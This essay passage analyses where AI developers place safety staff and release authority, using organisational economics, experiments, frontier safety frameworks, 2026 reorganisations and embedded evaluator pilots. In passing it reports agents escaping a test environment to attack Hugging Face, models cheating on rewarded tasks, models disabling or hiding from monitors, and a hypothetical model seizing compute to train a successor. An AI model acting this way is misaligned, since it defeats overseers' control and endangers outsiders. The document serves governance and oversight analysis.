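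A shared blind spot is worse, because adding reviewers doesn't help and just makes the launch look safer than it is. Suppose five of the 50 bad models in the table have a flaw that none of the company's tests can find. Every reviewer would pass them, and at 20 units each the company would lose 100 units, twice what all 50 good models could earn together. The company then needs better tests, or a rule against releasing that kind of model.

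### An informed subordinate with a different goal

The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model all want the same thing and differ only in judgment. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) studies a subordinate who knows more than the superior but wants something slightly different. The superior can either delegate the decision or ask for advice and then decide.

In a standard example, a company is deciding how many customers should get a new feature in its first week. The right number for the company is between zero and 1 million, with every value equally likely, and only the product head knows it. She always wants *b* million more customers than that. The company's loss is the square of the difference, in millions, between the number chosen and the right number.

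If the chief executive delegates, the product head always goes *b* too high, so the loss is *b*². If he decides without asking, his best guess is 500,000, and his average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegation beats an uninformed decision whenever *b* is less than the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29. For example, a product head who always wants 280,000 customers too many would do better than a chief executive who is guessing.

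When *b* is 0.1, asking the product head for advice works less well than delegating to her. If the chief executive believed whatever number he heard, she would add 100,000 to the right number. He knows this, so he can't take an exact number at face value, but she can credibly give him a vague answer. Under the best arrangement, she reports "low" when the right number is below 300,000 and "high" otherwise, and he then chooses 150,000 or 650,000. At exactly 300,000 she would like 400,000, which is equally far from both of his choices, so she has no reason to lie. The average loss is 0.031, about three times the 0.010 under delegation.

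If *b* is 0.4, she has so much reason to exaggerate that the chief executive can't believe even a vague answer. He has to guess and loses 0.083, which is still much less than the 0.160 he would lose by delegating.

Dessein's general result is that a superior should delegate to a better-informed subordinate unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the superior's uncertainty. *Information, delegation and communication* (Voskamp, 2019) explains that, in this example, the superior does better by delegating whenever the subordinate can give believable advice at all.

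A new model creates a lot of uncertainty, but this is a weaker reason to let deployment teams decide if the chief executive has sources of information other than the product head. The superior in the example has only the subordinate. Suppose instead that safety staff can tell the chief executive whether the right number is in the upper or lower half of the range. His loss from deciding without the product head's advice falls to 0.021, and delegation is now better only if *b* is below 0.14. Each time safety staff halve his uncertainty, they also halve the largest bias at which he should delegate.

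The squared loss also treats releasing to 200,000 customers too many as exactly as bad as releasing to 200,000 too few. That may be about right for a feature that occasionally gives bad restaurant advice, but releasing a dangerous model too widely can do far more harm than releasing it too narrowly.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A plausible reason is that a subordinate who expects a veto shapes each proposal to get past it, so the proposal reveals less about what she knows. This finding is evidence against giving safety staff a veto, but it may not apply to superiors who have their own information, and other models of the veto give different results. In Marino's model, a veto helps even when the subordinate's bias is small, because it discourages subordinates from proposing poor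 projects.

### When the only choice is yes or no

Many release decisions are yes-or-no choices. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) compares a superior who makes such a choice on a biased expert's advice with one who delegates it to the expert. If the superior has no information and the bias is small, the result is the same, because the superior always follows the advice. If the bias is large, the superior should ignore the advice, which means refusing a project that isn't worth the risk without good evidence.

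Their model can be used to calculate how large is too large. Suppose that half of all proposed launches are good, that a bad launch loses three times what a good one earns, and that the product head sees a test score between 0 and 1. In the version of the model used here, the frequency of scores rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 for good launches and falls in a straight line for bad ones. A product head who shared the company's interests would recommend launching at scores above 0.75, which would let through 44% of good launches and 6% of bad ones.

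Now suppose a good launch is worth three times as much to her as to the company, perhaps because of a promotion. She recommends launching above 0.5, which lets through 75% of good launches and 25% of bad ones, and the company breaks even. If a good launch were worth any more to her, the chief executive would do better to refuse every launch than to follow her recommendations.

Garfagnini and colleagues find that when the chief executive also has evidence, he should hear the product head's recommendation and then decide himself. Delegating the unclear cases to her works less well. A vote in which both must agree works worst, because she can be less careful when her approval alone no longer launches anything. In the earlier example, 15% of bad projects would pass both reviews instead of 9% if the need for a second approval led the first reviewer to pass 50% of them instead of 30%.

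That is a serious problem for two-signature rules, but it doesn't make them useless, because the two reviewers in the example still stop more bad projects together than either would alone. A company could also discourage careless approvals by recording each reviewer's verdict separately and later checking which verdicts turned out badly.

The right to decide can also matter less than it appears to. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive who always follows the product head's advice has only formal authority, but he has some real authority too if he sometimes rejects that advice because of what testers have shown him.

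Voskamp's own model has an example unusually close to AI safety, in which a clinic is deciding whether to release a psychiatric patient. The director knows how much money the release would save and leans slightly towards it, while the psychiatrist can spend time investigating the risk. If she learns the risk only roughly, it makes no difference which of them decides, provided they share as much information as they credibly can, but if she investigates fully, it is better for her to decide. By analogy, safety staff who have studied a danger thoroughly have a better claim to a decision than those who have run a few quick tests, although one stylised model in a master's thesis is weak evidence for a company policy.

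Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek show that decentralisation can work better than central control even when divisions badly need to coordinate, which is another traditional argument for centralising. In their model, a greater need for coordination makes self-interested division managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. These managers suffer when their divisions fail to coordinate, which gives them a reason to be honest. A deployment team may have less reason to be honest about harms to strangers, since it may not suffer much from them.

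### People in laboratories

Models can show what follows from their assumptions, but not how often people behave that way. To find that out, researchers have put groups in laboratories and controlled who could talk to whom.

The best-known experiment is by the psychologist Harold Leavitt, who described it in his thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), and published it as an article in 1951. He put people into groups of five and gave each person a card with several symbols. The group had to pass notes to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. In the "wheel", four people could write only to a fifth in the middle. In the "circle", each person could write to two neighbours, with nobody in the middle. Two other arrangements, a chain and a Y, were less centralised than the wheel but more centralised than the circle.

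The wheel groups soon learned to send everything to the person in the middle. They needed fewer notes and made fewer mistakes than the circle groups, but the people in the circle enjoyed the work more. This favours centralisation, though only for tasks such as comparing five cards, which one person can easily do once the information arrives. In later experiments with harder problems, groups without a centre often did better, probably because the person in the middle had too much to read and work out. An AI company's chief executive also faces problems much harder than comparing cards.

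*Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets* (Shaw and Rothschild, 1956) reports an experiment that ran for several days. When everyone could write to everyone, groups mostly settled into doing so, while groups with a central member worked through that person. Groups in which each person could reach several others, but not all of them, seemed completely disorganised. An arrangement between these two may therefore be worse than either, at least if nobody has decided who should collect the information.

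Centralisation can also protect independent thinking. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* reports an experiment in which 1,620 people worked on problems where an established answer had stopped being right. A central group can help by keeping the people outside it from sharing directly with each other, so they don't all copy the old answer. The same reasoning would support having two teams of testers examine a model separately and report to one person before comparing notes.

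Military researchers wanted something more like staff work, so they built a game called ELICIT. Typically, 17 players receive 68 short facts about a fictional terrorist attack and try to work out who will attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. No player starts with enough facts to solve the problem alone. In a hierarchical team, players belong to four groups whose leaders report to a coordinator, and ordinary members share only within their own group. An "edge" team has no ranks, and anyone can share with anyone.

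Early trials with people tended to favour the edge teams, which were usually faster and more accurate. But edge teams have both fewer bosses and more open communication, so either could explain the result. If open communication explains it, a company could get most of the benefit by sharing its test results with more people, without changing who makes the launch decision. Alberts and colleagues studied simulated teams playing a version of the same game, where the rule for sharing facts also affected how much a team learned. Other experimenters varied how much the players trusted each other, and found that the effect of the organisation depended strongly on trust.

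The game leaves out conflicting incentives, which are the hardest part of a release decision. Every player wants the right answer, and no one earns a bonus if the team decides that there won't be an attack. The game also has a correct solution, which the team can check at the end.

Orr and Nissen, in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, also ran computer simulations of edge organisations under industrial-era and 21st-century conditions. Simulations are easy to repeat, but they can't show human behaviour that the programmers didn't include. The military research programme that popularised edge organisations funded part of this work, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

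### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are easier to study than people because a researcher can give the same job to the same agents many times and change only how they work together.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and task. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, fixing software and planning in the game Minecraft. Every design had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team could use less computation than an agent working alone. The table gives the averages.

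| Design | Who checks the work | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | The agents check each other | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinating agent | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator and other agents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

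The 17.2 figure is for independent agents, which work alone and never see each other's answers, while a program joins their results without comparing them. Armies don't delegate this way. The decentralised design, in which agents discuss the problem until they agree, is closer to delegation, and its figure is 7.8. Comparing 7.8 with the 4.4 for central control is therefore fairer than comparing 17.2 with 4.4, because that larger gap mostly reflects whether answers are checked.

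The 17.2 figure estimates how much extra work came from coordination failures, based on records of what the agents wrote. It does not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong, which would be impossible because a single agent failed 53% of the tasks. For final results, Kim and colleagues put the error rate of teams at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The averages in the table suggest that this increase comes mainly from the independent design. After they accounted for other differences between designs, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success.

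In a more detailed breakdown, the centralised design did slightly better than the decentralised one, but having another agent check the work seems to matter more than whether that agent is in charge. Independent agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the decentralised design and 8.3% for the centralised one. The contradiction rates were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1% respectively.

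Success rates depended much more on the task than on the team's design. In financial analysis, where agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, and the decentralised team reached 61%. In the Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the centralised team's success rate fell from 57% to 28%. One centralised team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe and check the stock, although a single agent could do the whole job in three steps.

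Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. This is their most robust result, but the threshold will probably move as models improve, and the study's strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's. The best team size is also unsettled. Kim and colleagues argue that with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little capacity to reason well. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studied agents building web applications, found that computing use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight.

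Centralised teams of agents doing web research performed better with strong workers under a weak coordinator than with weak workers under a strong one. If the same is true of people, a company with one outstanding safety expert might do better to have that person test models than approve other people's tests. However, the finding comes from a single type of task, and it is very uncertain whether it applies to people.

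For safety staff, the main limitation is that the scoring ignored how serious an error was. An agent lost a point for any wrong answer, so a design that is right 48% of the time but occasionally does something disastrous would beat one that is right 46% of the time and never does.

### Companies in the Great Recession

Companies provide evidence from decisions with real money at stake. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) studied whether delegation helped firms during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Local knowledge becomes more valuable in turbulent times, which favours delegation. But a crisis also calls for painful decisions that local managers may avoid, such as closing a plant, which favours central control.

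Aghion and colleagues used two large datasets, one on firms in ten OECD countries and the other on US establishments. They measured how much power headquarters had given to local plant managers before the recession, so the delegation they measured couldn't have been a response to it. In the industries that the recession hit hardest, decentralised firms did better than centralised ones. Measuring turbulence by changes in firms' products or by stock market volatility gave similar results.

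In an earlier version of the research, Aghion and colleagues estimated that differences in decentralisation accounted for about 15% of the differences between countries in economic growth after the crisis. Decentralised firms in the worst-hit industries were also more likely to survive.

This is the best evidence here that delegation can help real organisations under pressure, but it does not come from a randomised experiment. Firms with capable plant managers may have delegated more, and those managers would have helped in a recession anyway. Aghion and colleagues tested some other explanations, including managers' fear of bankruptcy, and their result held up. They also accept that decentralisation will be the wrong choice in many environments.

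The finding is harder to apply to an AI developer. A plant manager who cuts the wrong product mostly hurts the firm, and the damage appears in its sales. Someone who releases a dangerous model may hurt people outside the company while its sales go up, and the company would count as a success in data like these. The result supports giving product teams more freedom over prices and features when the market is changing quickly, but it gives much weaker support for letting them judge a model's weapons-related risks.

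### Measuring disasters that did not happen

Almost all of these studies measure output, accuracy or speed. Safety staff exist largely to prevent rare disasters, and it would take a very long time to learn from ordinary experience which arrangement prevents more of them.

Suppose that ten developers each release five major models a year, for a total of 500 over ten years. Under one approval rule, one release in 500 is a disaster, and under a stricter rule, one in 1,000 is. The chance of seeing no disaster in those ten years is 37% under the first rule and 61% under the second. A decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the developers had chosen the stricter rule, and a single disaster wouldn't prove that they had chosen the looser one.

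A company could learn faster by testing its reviewers. It might prepare 40 realistic release files, hide a serious danger in 20 of them, and see which ones the reviewers approve. The company could then estimate how often its reviewers approve safe and dangerous files, which correspond to the 90% and 30% in Sah and Stiglitz's model. The test would also show whether two reviewers miss the same dangers, which matters at least as much as how many each one misses. The estimates would be rough. If a reviewer approved six of the 20 dangerous files, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%. Repeating the test every few months would narrow the range.

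Reviewers who know that a file might be a test will probably be more careful than usual, and no one's bonus depends on whether a fictional launch goes ahead. The exercise would therefore tend to show how well people can spot a danger, but not whether they would speak up about it the week before a real release.

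## Where AI developers place their safety staff

Whether safety reviewers speak up in the week before a release depends partly on who sets their pay and who can overrule them. AI developers publish a fair amount about who makes release decisions, but very little about who appraises their safety staff. Most of what outsiders know about reporting lines comes from news coverage of reorganisations, and OpenAI disputes one of the most important reports.

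### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions, much as an army does. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest, though OpenAI plans to revise it. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for each model the framework covers, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

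In military terms, the advisory group is staff and the chief executive is the risk acceptance authority. The group has little protection. Leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not get a second term. The framework also sets no minimum rank for the person the chief executive designates, who could be the head of the product awaiting launch. OpenAI could easily copy the Department of the Air Force's rule against delegating risk decisions merely for convenience.

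The board's power to reverse a decision is a stronger check, but only if the board hears about the problem in time. The framework doesn't require a release to wait for the committee's review. The board could still withdraw most models after a bad launch, but it couldn't recall published weights.

The framework covers internal use less thoroughly. It applies to an AI agent that only employees use if it is a substantial advance on earlier systems, and the advisory group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, allows for approval of internal use but doesn't name a separate approver.

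More people can now stop some internal work than can approve a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors training runs and tests in which models use tools. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because it makes people justify continuing as well as stopping. But OpenAI doesn't say whether one team can order a pause when the other two object. That could matter a lot, since the research team usually has the most to lose from a pause.

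Anthropic gives more formal power to a single official and has no standing advisory committee like OpenAI's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve developers and found that only Anthropic had a dedicated executive risk officer, whom it calls the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

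Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the decision-makers or an adviser who challenges them. The difference matters because an official who approves a launch shares the blame if it goes wrong, and may then be slow to look for mistakes. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting staff report policy violations to the officer anonymously and by promising a way to pass reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. Some of these details may have changed, because Anthropic released a third version of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were writing.

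Outsiders can learn much less about the other large developers. Microsoft delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives and has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define that officer's duties. Meta mentions a leadership team, and xAI's procedure for approving a release is vague. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Its employees may know which bodies these are, but outsiders can't check whether the right one made a decision.

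### Boards and internal auditors

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. The median governance score was 20%, although a company that copied the group's best practice on every point would have scored 75%. The table shows the governance results for six of the twelve.

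| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% |

Internal audit is a unit independent of management that tests whether controls work and reports to the board. Seven of the twelve frameworks gave it no role. Oddly, OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a launch but provides no auditors to tell it when it should. Like a general with no trusted observer to send to the front, the board's committee gets its information under the framework largely from the leaders whose decisions it reviews.

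Microsoft got the highest score for internal audit because its framework falls under the company's independent audit procedures, though it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed the rules. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, limited to procedure, so reviewers could confirm that someone had signed a test report but not that the tests were adequate.

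These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Amazon and Meta both scored zero on internal audit, though both almost certainly have internal auditors whom their AI frameworks don't mention. Scores may also overstate what a company does. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

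Still, the low governance scores are harder to excuse than some of the others. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model won't deceive its developer, but banks have had risk officers and audit departments for decades.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing the largest risks, owning them, monitoring how the company manages them, and giving the board assurance that the process works.

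The Code describes one structure that it presumes to be good enough, but doesn't require it. In this structure, a board committee or another independent body oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. An executive who runs neither monitors those risks, and someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance. This is close to the U.S. Army's split between commanders who accept risks and safety officers who review them.

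OpenAI has given oversight under the EU rules to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI OpCo, an American company in the group, is responsible for complying with California's law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't name the executive who does the independent monitoring, though it is only the public summary of what OpenAI prepared for the EU.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is less specific. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and which internal governance practices ensure that they do so. The law doesn't specify who should report to whom. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December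 2025 and was due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Instead of writing "the head of safety must approve every release", a company could write "we will consult safety staff as appropriate", which is hard to break. The EU's approach partly avoids this problem by describing the jobs that someone must do.

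### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI had broken up safety teams before. In 2024 it closed its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. In February 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated purpose.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems at the same time. OpenAI had now moved its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

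In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

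In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. A small clue is that OpenAI's May framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the officials who can propose changes to it. The company's August statement did not mention that post, though the omission doesn't prove that the post is vacant.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that in early September Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, close to the people who handle lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

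The table separates the effects of these changes, though its information column is partly guesswork.

| Change | Reporting line | Information | Authority to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety teams | Now under the same vice-president as research | Probably reaches researchers sooner | No reported change |
| OpenAI's Preparedness work | Subject leads answer to the head of safety, according to OpenAI | Divided by subject below the head of safety | No reported change |
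| Google's responsibility team | From DeepMind to global affairs | Probably further from unreleased models | No reported change |

None of these teams appears to have lost a right to block a release. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee had the final say before and after July. But a reorganisation can change the advice a chief executive hears without changing the rules about who decides.

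The July change put safety staff under a research executive, who may not care much about a launch date because research is separate from the deployment team. The conflict of interest is probably sharper during training, when the researchers are the line, doing the work that safety staff check. If safety staff want to stop a training run and researchers want to continue, Glaese can settle the disagreement quickly, which is an advantage, but the chief executive may never learn that they disagreed. As head of research, Glaese also can't be the independent monitor in the EU Code's model structure, though OpenAI may well have given the monitoring job to someone else.

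The Google move looks worse, at least from the little that is public. Leaving DeepMind could have made the team more independent of the people who build the models. But a global affairs department handles a company's relations with governments, so it may not welcome bad news about a Google model either. The team seems to have given up some early knowledge without clearly gaining more freedom to use what it still learns.

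### Should safety staff belong to the teams they check?

The best argument for embedding safety staff in research is that much of their work is now engineering. In August, OpenAI described applying its alignment methods at more stages of training and improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour so that training can reinforce the good parts. If a model cheats on its tasks, a separate safety team can report it, but someone who works on the training run can also change the reward that led to the cheating.

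Embedded staff also learn of problems early. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The paper argues for outside evaluators, but its point about timing applies to employees too.

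If every researcher treats safety as part of the job, a company has hundreds of people looking for problems instead of a few dozen. A separate safety department can discourage this by letting everyone else assume that someone else is handling it.

The first argument for separation is that some dangers become apparent only when specialists' findings are combined. For example, the cybersecurity lead might find that a model can break into some of the company's servers, while the self-improvement lead finds that it can run small training experiments without help. Each result might fall below its own threshold for concern, but a model with both abilities might seize computing power and use it to train a successor. Somebody needs time to read both reports and think about them together.

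OpenAI's answer, in effect, is that Jain can combine the findings. That is reasonable if the job explicitly includes this and Jain has staff to help. But a head of safety running a large department could easily read three reassuring reports and never put them together. A dedicated team is less likely to miss the connection because it has fewer other duties.

Separate staff can also object more freely, since the person whose project they criticise doesn't control their careers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, described the freedom to work on risks without fear as "an essential safety mechanism". OpenAI had dismissed all three from its safety staff the week before, so they were not neutral. They asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, because employees who have to guess what will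 get them fired will tend to keep quiet. That argument holds whoever was right about the dismissals, and it applies to both embedded and separate staff.

The arguments for embedding safety staff and for separating them conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about where staff work and what they know, and the second is mostly about who can punish them and who combines their findings. A company could get most of the benefits of both by embedding safety engineers, giving them a second reporting line to the head of safety, and keeping a small central group that reads all their findings.

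OpenAI's arrangement may be fairly close to this, if its account is right and Jain has real control over the subject leads' careers. Its weakness is that one level up, safety and research both report to the same vice-president. Having the head of safety report directly to the chief executive would fix that without taking anyone out of the research teams. The drawback is that the chief executive would have to settle more disputes, some of them trivial.

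No developer appears to have published evidence on whether a reorganisation changed what its testers found or how often leaders followed their advice. The argument therefore rests on incentives and on analogies with other organisations. The incentives seem clear enough to justify independent pay and promotion, but not to show that a separate team finds more dangers than an embedded one.

### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

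A developer can't promote or dismiss an outside evaluator, although it can refuse to invite one back. The usual problem has been evaluators' limited access to information. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Access was already improving by then. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR study their most capable internal models for a report on the risks of AI development, and had shared some private information about how they used them.

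After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research, METR and Transluce have quite different jobs at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether models have tried to do so during tests or internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Transluce's staff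 will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but it isn't much of an independent check.

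Apollo's publication terms are considerably better than METR's were in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the missing material affects the result. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

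Critics argue that none of this amounts to employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

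Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but considers it well short of what Altman promised, and that seems right. The rule about unapproved employees is probably the most damaging limit. An engineer worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to raise it with the company listening, and may be the only person who knows where the assessors should look. The lack of Slack access matters for a similar reason. Employees learn many things by accident, such as from a complaint in a channel they happened to open. An assessor with a list of approved documents will mostly learn only what someone thought to include.

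An assessment lasting six weeks or four months may also be too short for employees to start trusting the assessors the way German units gradually came to trust their weekly visitors. A permanent programme would allow more time for this and let evaluators compare one model with the next.

The pilot gives the assessors no authority to decide anything. If Apollo's team finds that a model has been trying to disable its monitors, the team can warn OpenAI immediately and publish its findings later, but OpenAI's staff and leaders will still decide whether to keep the model running.

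## Commercial pressure and company hierarchy

The military argument for speed depends on having an enemy to outpace, but an AI developer has no single enemy. Rival companies compete for its customers, attackers try to misuse or steal its models, and sometimes a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. The company has a different amount of time to respond to each of these threats, and acting quickly against one may not help against the others.

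### Rivals, attackers and malfunctioning models

Of the pressures on an AI developer, competition from rivals usually leaves the most time to respond. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases come roughly 110 days apart. At that pace, a developer that spends two more weeks on tests loses about an eighth of a cycle. It may also lose some customers, but it can win them back with its next model. Rivals can also agree to slow down, which armies in battle rarely do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman has backed the plan, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

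Attackers leave a company less time to act. If someone finds a prompt that gets a model to help break into hospital networks, the harm continues until the company fixes the weakness. The company needs to respond quickly, but launching models quickly doesn't help and may give attackers a less thoroughly tested model.

Developers can have the least time to respond when a model malfunctions. An agent with the wrong permissions could delete thousands of files while a manager is still reading the first alert. Other malfunctions, such as slightly worse medical advice, cause harm slowly. Most malfunctioning models aren't adversaries, so Boyd's ideas about confusing an opponent don't apply to them, though a model that hides its behaviour from its monitors is more like one.

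The time limits in this table are guesses.

| Opponent | Time limit | What the company must do quickly | Effect of a hurried launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Weeks or months | Offer a better model | Wins customers sooner |
| Attacker | Hours or days | Close the gap in the safeguards | Gives attackers a less tested target |
| Malfunctioning model | Minutes or hours | Restrict or stop the model | Makes malfunctions more likely |

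When an executive argues that the company has to move faster, it helps to ask which opponent they have in mind. A company could release a model every month and still take a week to repair a broken safeguard. If the same engineers do both jobs, frequent releases could even slow repairs.

Staying ahead of rivals might itself be good for safety, because a careful leader can set standards and pay for research that a struggling company couldn't afford. But this depends on staying ahead for several years, and two weeks of testing will seldom decide whether a company does. Every developer that thinks of itself as the careful one can also make the same argument, which leads them all to hurry.

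Outsiders would also bear much of the harm from a bad launch. Suppose launching a month early earns a company an extra $200 million but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. If the company would have to pay at most $100 billion of this, its own expected loss is $100 million, so the early launch looks profitable. The expected loss to everyone is $1 billion, five times the gain. Mission command can't fix this, because it only helps subordinates carry out their superiors' purpose, and the launch would be a mistake even if everyone in the company fully shared that purpose.

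### When executives want the launch too

People inside a company often don't share one purpose. If a deployment team's promotions depend on launches, moving the release decision up the hierarchy may not give it to someone less biased. Dessein's model compares a biased subordinate with a superior who wants what is best for the organisation, but a chief executive with a large shareholding, investors to satisfy and a rival about to launch may want the release just as much as the product head does.

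The 2008 financial crisis is some evidence that seniority doesn't remove this bias. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, summarise two earlier studies. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had stronger financial incentives to serve shareholders did no better in the crisis, and perhaps worse. Those chief executives lost a great deal of their own money, which suggests that they hadn't seen the danger. Beltratti and Stulz studied 98 banks and found that those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse. They attribute this to the boards pushing for risks that seemed at the time likely to create wealth.

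Sending a decision to the board isn't enough if the directors think mainly about the share price. They need a reason to care about people outside the company, and they need information that doesn't come only from executives who want to launch.

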